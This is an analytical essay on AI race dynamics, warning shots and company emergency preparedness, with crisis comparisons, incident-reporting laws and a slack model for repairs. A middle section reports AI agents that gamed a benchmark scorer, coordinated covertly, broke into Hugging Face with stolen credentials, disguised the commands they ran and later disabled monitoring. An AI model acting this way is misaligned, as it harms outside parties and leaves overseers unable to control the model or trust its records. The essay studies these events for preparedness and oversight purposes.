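Suppose a warning shot convinces both governments that the harm from a disaster would be 200 instead of 60. If each thinks its rival is as likely to succeed as it is, the warning doesn't change how much either wants to go first. If each trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the warning makes both more eager to go first. For example, if a government gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 40%, the advantage of going first rises from 46 to 60.

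The formula also suggests that evidence that nobody can yet control such a system should slow a race more than evidence of how much damage it could do. If an accident convinces both governments that the chance of success is only 10%, the advantage of going first falls from 40 to zero.

Neither payoff covers the case in which nobody deploys, which would be worth zero to each state. If one state deploys, their combined expected loss is 20 when each would lose 60 in a disaster, and 160 when each would lose 200. An agreement not to deploy is therefore much more valuable when the states fear a larger loss, but neither can safely stop unless it can check that the other has stopped too.

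### What earlier crises produced

A treaty adds a correction option only if it helps someone find or repair a mistake before the harm is permanent.

| Crisis | Response | Delay | What it helped people correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Direct line between Moscow and Washington | 8 months | Misunderstandings between the two governments |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Industry body that inspects American nuclear plants | 9 months | Unsafe practices at those plants |
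| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions on nuclear accidents | 5 months | Late warnings and slow help after an accident |
| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years | Damage to the ozone layer |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic agreement | 5 years | Less than its supporters hoped, since nobody can enforce it |

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications line, which gave them a quick way to clear up a misunderstanding before anyone launched a missile. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty reduced fallout but wouldn't have helped either leader correct a mistake during a crisis. Still, *The Option Space* describes both measures as the foundation for wider arms agreements in 1968 and 1972.

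When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government tried to hide it. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed abnormal radiation. Within five months, states had agreed on two conventions, one requiring early notification of an accident and the other covering assistance. They could move quickly because the IAEA already had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty and the Soviet Union as a member. The fallout also crossed borders, and its source was easy to trace.

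The severity of a disaster doesn't explain how people respond to it. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The accident at Three Mile Island, an American plant, released very little radiation and led to no treaty. But US companies set up an inspection body afterwards, and it became the model for a worldwide one after Chernobyl. A small accident can therefore prepare people to respond to a larger one.

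The ozone case also depended on preparation. Scientists warned about the chemicals in 1974, and the industry resisted rules for a decade. By the time researchers found the hole in 1985, the UN's environment agency had a framework for a treaty and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell.

COVID-19 killed far more people, and the response to it supports Soares, though not completely. Governments did agree on a binding treaty in 2025, but the United States isn't part of it. They never agreed on whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, which made cooperation harder. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis of which events might persuade people to halt AI development, society has also done surprisingly little cheap preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater.

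These are a few well-known cases chosen by hand, so they can't prove which conditions matter, but they give an idea of how quickly responses come. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, or about 22 weeks, and the example company has a 25-week lead if open models are four months behind. An agreement negotiated that quickly could just arrive in time if the accident happened as soon as training ended, but all the other responses would have been too slow.

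### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest AI warning shot so far began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

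The agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with the research organization Redwood Research, reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they started large joint projects to fool the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

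*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to get in. They also looked for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent at some point made it look as if it ran one command while it ran another, although METR saw this only on a small scale.

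The attack wound down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. OpenAI hadn't known that it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company was running the agents and could have stopped them, but it didn't know that it needed to use this correction option.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected a much smaller incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls it a major warning shot and fears it may be the last clear one. These agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and agents that tried as hard to fool people might leave less evidence. In late August, Cotra predicted that within six months leading agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

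People can still disagree about what the incident revealed. One answer in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model subverting security in a way that only an escape attempt could explain would be an adequate warning shot. OpenAI's agents, however, subverted security to cheat on a test. A reader of Cotra's essay wondered whether the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. That explanation isn't very reassuring, since agents will have many other hard tasks, but it makes the incident easier to dismiss.

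The Hugging Face break-in also didn't disrupt ordinary people's lives, so it was easy for the public to ignore. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two earlier cyberattacks, neither of which used capable AI agents. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was technically impressive and cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours, but it drew little lasting attention outside the security community. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company stopped its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

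### What the responses added

OpenAI's own changes added the most direct capacity to correct mistakes. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks. It also said it was isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These measures should help the company notice and contain the next such attack. But according to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so the new capacity isn't very secure.

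METR's investigation showed the public what had happened, but METR couldn't order OpenAI to change anything. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation could cover and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes a loss. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for a law that would make companies submit to investigations after serious incidents, with the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the worst. If these investigations became routine, they would be a new correction option, and this one, done by invitation,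 is a useful precedent.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about 18 weeks after the attack began, which is as long as the example company's whole plan. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but told the public about only 27. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

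The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, although a court might well count differently. The state also wants the profits from the alleged violations and binding orders to change OpenAI's practices. Such orders could add a correction option, because a judge could enforce them after the public had lost interest. So far the suit has mainly revealed information.

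The federal government's response has added fewer correction options. On 29 September, the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord. Robles (2026) notes in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies signed the accord voluntarily and would effectively police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

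Five days later, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the head of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief, and its declared purpose is to keep America in the lead. But Trump didn't say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). His statements about AI risk also changed during the autumn, so developers can't base plans on them.

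This incident is not a good reason to restrict open weights, though there may be other reasons to do so. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A ban on open models wouldn't have prevented the attack, and Hugging Face used an open model to analyze it.

### Shocks that slow development

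A fall in the stock market could also give developers more time. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists a crash linked to AI as a possible warning shot. It would be a poor warning, because investors may sell for reasons unrelated to safety. Its main benefit would be that companies could afford fewer new chips, which would have much the same effect as a blockade that cut off the supply.

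Suppose a lack of money slows the growth of computing power from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, while algorithms still improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 4.5-fold a year instead of ninefold. An open rival that would have needed 25 weeks to catch up now needs about 37, if effective compute is all that holds it back. That gives the example company time for two corrections instead of none.

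But the company is short of money too. If it lays off half its safety staff and repairs take 16 weeks instead of 8, it has time for only one repair. Its managers may also want to release the model early because they need the income. These pressures can start within days, whereas by Interconnects' estimate funding trouble takes months to show in Chinese rivals' models. The company could therefore cut its safety work first and gain the longer lead over its rivals only after releasing the model.

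Limits on building data centers work in a similar way, but they apply only where a government imposes them. Existing data centers keep running, and algorithms keep improving. If every leading country limited construction, developers everywhere would have more time between models. If only the example company's country did, the company's current model would keep its lead because it has already finished training. But the company's next model would come later while foreign rivals continued at their old pace, so the lead would shrink. In either case, the extra time would help people find a flaw only if they used it to look for one.

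### A checklist

A planner can ask five questions about any shock that seems likely to help. The answers in the table are judgements based on the cases above.

| Question | Chernobyl | COVID-19 | Hugging Face break-in | Fall in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause visible and agreed? | Yes | No | The events are, but their meaning is disputed | No |
| Is a remedy ready? | Yes, experts could draft one quickly | Partly | Partly, better isolation and monitoring | No |
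| Does someone have the authority to act? | Yes, states working through the IAEA | Weakly | OpenAI does, and a court may | Only each company's managers |
| Do rivals face the same pressure? | Yes, fallout crossed borders | No, countries competed for vaccines | Partly | Unevenly, since some have more money |
| Is there time left? | Yes | Yes, before the next pandemic | Perhaps only months | Yes, but the extra time comes late |

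It matters who answers the first question, because people may draw different conclusions from the same event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes its writer's alarm at ChatGPT to years spent thinking about what such a machine would mean. Someone who hadn't done that thinking might have seen only a clever program. A reader's comment under that piece adds that if nothing terrible follows the first few near misses, people come to regard the next one as normal. OpenAI's 80 incidents may have had that effect inside the company.

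Non-Western governments might also react to a shock. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. China already has a general emergency law that covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Chinese officials might therefore have a remedy ready after an accident that harmed China, but they might see an accident at an American company as just a rival's problem.

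Suppose that in week 6 of the example company's plan, another developer's AI system shuts down power grids in several countries for a week. Everyone agrees on the cause. If governments negotiate as quickly as they did after Chernobyl, they will reach an agreement around week 28. By then, the company will have released its model, and open models will have caught up.

Governments that have prepared a response could immediately order every developer to stop training new models for 8 weeks, while allowing tests and repairs to continue. Open models would then catch up in week 33 instead of week 25, and the company could correct one serious flaw with seven weeks to spare. But if the order applies only in the company's own country, foreign open models would still catch up in week 25. One correction would then put the company a week behind, and its next model would be up to 8 weeks late. The company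 therefore shouldn't schedule a repair in the extra 8 weeks until it knows its rivals have stopped too.

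## What to arrange before a shock

A company can't choose which shock it will face, and once one arrives, it is too late to secure the model weights or train a deputy. An assessor can check six preparations, starting with the one the company has to finish before the others.

### Six preparations and how to check them

The company should secure the weights before training starts, because a thief can copy them as soon as they exist. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) adds that a theft would weaken the government's ability to respond. METR's template requires security against most attackers before a company develops a model that succeeds half the time at hacking problems that take an expert eight hours. The company has to forecast that ability because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

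The best evidence that a company can keep attackers out is a break-in test by outsiders, finished before training begins. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) defines a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A company could hire a similar team of testers for about the same money. Passing the test wouldn't show that the company could stop a state.

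The schedule also needs room for at least one repair. The example company can promise customers its model for week 26 and release it earlier if nobody finds a serious flaw. It will lose some impatient customers, and it has to keep chips and staff free for a repair. An assessor should read the sales contracts, because the plan's eight spare weeks are little use for repairs if the sales team has promised the model for week 18.

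The next thing to arrange is a written list of triggers, which are events that oblige a named person to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how AI companies use such "if-then" rules for dangerous capabilities, but the example company also needs them for outside events.

| Event | Who acts | Time limit | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder reaches the servers that hold the weights | Head of security | 1 hour | Cut outside connections and assume a theft |
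| A rival publishes a model that seems equally capable | Safety lead | 1 week | Test it, and keep every stage meanwhile |
| A government orders early deployment | Chief executive | 1 day | Ask it to keep the previous model installed and report flaws |
| A new method raises expected effective compute by more than half | Head of training | Before using it | Stop and request a new approval |
| The safety lead or a quarter of the safety staff leave within a month | A director the chief executive can't dismiss | 2 days | Pause the release for up to 4 weeks |

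The list takes a few days to write, but the main burden comes whenever a trigger goes off. An assessor can check the list by asking the people on it, without warning, what they would do and whether their deputies have the same power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident plan with steps for detecting, investigating and containing a problem, but the public description sets no time limit for containing one.

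The *Code of Practice for GPAI* suggests that executives such as the head of research or the head of product should manage the response to serious incidents. They know the system well, but they have the most to lose from stopping it. The Code therefore calls for another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, to monitor the risk. The example company should also let that executive stop a model.

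Engineers need to rehearse falling back to the earlier model. They can begin by switching 1% of customers back for an hour and work up to switching all of them for a night. Customers get slightly worse answers that night, and someone has to keep the old model's filters up to date while it is the fallback. The log of the last rehearsal should include who ordered the switch and how long it took.

Contacts take little effort to arrange. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large developers to give the state a main contact and two substitutes. That helps officials reach the company, but the company also needs the number of an official who will understand the call. It should agree with cloud hosts on what proof they need to cut off a customer running stolen weights. It can also agree with rivals to exchange warnings about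 flaws, although rivals will learn from its warnings where it is weak. An assessor can test these arrangements by calling the contacts on a Sunday night.

Finally, the company should publish what it will do if a competitor moves first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives such a statement some legal force. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must follow its own published safety framework or pay up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the threshold, that is about 18 hours' revenue. The company may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a promise the day a rival moves and explain why a month later. The statement would be more credible if it said that any weakening takes effect only 30 days after the company announces it. The company would then have to keep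 the promise for those 30 days, even while losing customers.

### What the law requires in an emergency

Three American states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's Code is voluntary but helps companies comply with the binding AI Act.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Does theft of the weights count by itself? |
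|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois (SB 315, from January 2027) | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, within 5 days |

In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But companies must report a theft of the weights only if it results in death or injury, or in a catastrophe such as more than $1 billion of damage. If a government stole the example company's weights in week 10, these laws might not require the company to report it. An earlier version of New York's act listed the theft itself as a reportable incident, according to the National Law Review. The final version, signed in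 March 2026, moved closer to California's definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Shock | How fast it can happen | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | About 4.5 hours for two terabytes | An EU report within 5 days of discovery |
| A rival's open release | The same day | Nothing, but the release is public anyway |
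| A government order | Days, since Anthropic had three to answer the Pentagon | Very little |
| A breakthrough that improves a finished model | Days | Under the EU Code, a full new risk assessment before the changed model goes on sale |
| A governance crisis | Five days at OpenAI | Protection for safety staff who report dangers |

Every reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. If the example company discovered its loss 34 days after the break-in, as Fireworks did, its EU report might arrive on day 39. Under the Code, reasonable suspicion is enough to start the deadline, so a company that assumes a theft at once would report much earlier. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, so even if OpenAI had noticed it immediately, a report on the fifth day would have come after it ended.

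The state laws are weakest in a geopolitical crisis. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The laws are more useful in a governance crisis. California requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. But directors may see these reports only once a quarter, which is too slow for a dispute that lasts a week. Staff can also report directly to the state's attorney general.

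Reporting an incident does not by itself contain it. The states' reporting rules let officials review a report and pass it on to other agencies, but not order the company to stop a model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require companies to notify an agency within 24 hours so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could then require other developers to improve their security as well.

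Audits help before a shock rather than during one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first state requirement of its kind, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must assess whether the company has given senior staff real power to carry out its safety rules. This is a good way to find out whether the safety lead can stop a release, but the example company could release two models between audits.

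### Government plans

Companies also need someone to call in an emergency. Wasil and colleagues imagined three emergencies, including a foreign theft of model weights and an AI that escapes control while speeding up research. In the escape scenario, worried employees could have warned the government but didn't know whom to call. Their proposals include a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency, auditors who work inside the companies, an emergency unit, written plans with triggers, and regular drills. The auditors would be especially useful in a theft, since they could learn of it without waiting for the company to report it.

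The United States still had gaps in its preparations in November 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the government's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but found it unclear who would carry it out and with what authority. RAND's exercises let players rehearse advising a president, but a drill for these shocks would also have to test whether a company's warning reaches the president's advisers. China has more specific guidance. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

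There is still little research on emergencies in which an AI itself is out of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do after control is lost, and proposes a framework that covers containing the system, neutralizing the threat and making society more resilient. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also recommends prevention through a strong safety culture and systems that are secure by design. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, offer policymakers tools they can use now. A company writing its plan in 2026 can draw on all of these, but it shouldn't assume that its government has a tested plan.

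### Where the preparations conflict

Secrecy protects the weights but makes outside review harder. The Illinois General Assembly chose a compromise in which auditors see unredacted documents, but the company may require them to work on its premises and may restrict their notes. An auditor without notes will struggle to compare this year's controls with last year's. Keeping training methods secret hinders review more than keeping the weights secret. Testers have to know when a method changes, but an auditor can check how a company guards the weights without receiving a copy.

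A larger lead gives the company more time, but racing to extend it may push rivals into hurrying or frighten a foreign government into sabotage. Speeding up repairs is a safer way to gain spare time because it gives rivals no reason for fear. If the company needs one repair, making it two weeks faster helps as much as a lead two weeks longer.

Firm triggers stop managers from arguing their way out of a pause, but they can also cause needless pauses. Suppose each plan has a 2% chance of a real theft and a 20% chance of a false alarm. Ten out of eleven alarms would then be false. If each alarm stopped work for two weeks, the average delay would be about three days per plan. That is bearable, but staff might start ignoring the alarms. With two-day stops, the average delay would be less than half a day. Automatic responses should therefore be short and easy to undo, such as cutting a connection.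 Releasing a model early or ending the partner stage should always require a decision by someone who has looked at the evidence.

### The revised plan

The revised plan keeps all 18 weeks of the original stages. It adds a week after the laboratory tests for outside auditors to check the results, and another just before release for the people on the trigger list to confirm that no trigger has gone off unnoticed. The fallback rehearsal and the half-day exercise fit into the staff stage. A model without serious flaws now comes out in week 20 instead of week 18.

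The company can recover some of this time by preparing for repairs. Suppose it spends 2 of the 8 weeks in a repair finding free chips, assembling a team and agreeing which tests to repeat. If it settles all that in advance, a repair takes 6 weeks.

slack = lead − 20 weeks − 6 weeks × number of corrections

| Corrections | Original plan, in weeks | Revised plan, in weeks | Slack with a 25-week lead | Slack with a 38-week lead |
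|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| One | 26 | 26 | −1 | 12 |
| Two | 34 | 32 | −7 | 6 |
| Three | 42 | 38 | −13 | 0 |

The revision adds two weeks if the model is sound, makes no difference to the total time if the model needs one correction, and saves two weeks if it needs two. If the preparations do not shorten repairs, the revision adds two weeks in every case.

Late security work could cause a much longer delay. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, partly to secure the weights. If the example company did the same while open rivals kept to their own schedule, its lead would shrink from 25 weeks to 19, a week too short even with a flawless model. It can avoid most of this delay by starting the security work while it is still testing the previous model.

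After a theft in week 10, the revised plan has a slack of −10 weeks against the thief, compared with −8 for the original plan, only because the revised plan is longer. The preparations make a theft less likely and the response quicker, but they can't restore the lead.

A company whose open rivals are only 64 days behind has a lead of 17 weeks, so it would be three weeks short before making any repairs. It would have to finish the stages anyway or drop some of them. It should decide which before training starts and include the decision in its public statement.
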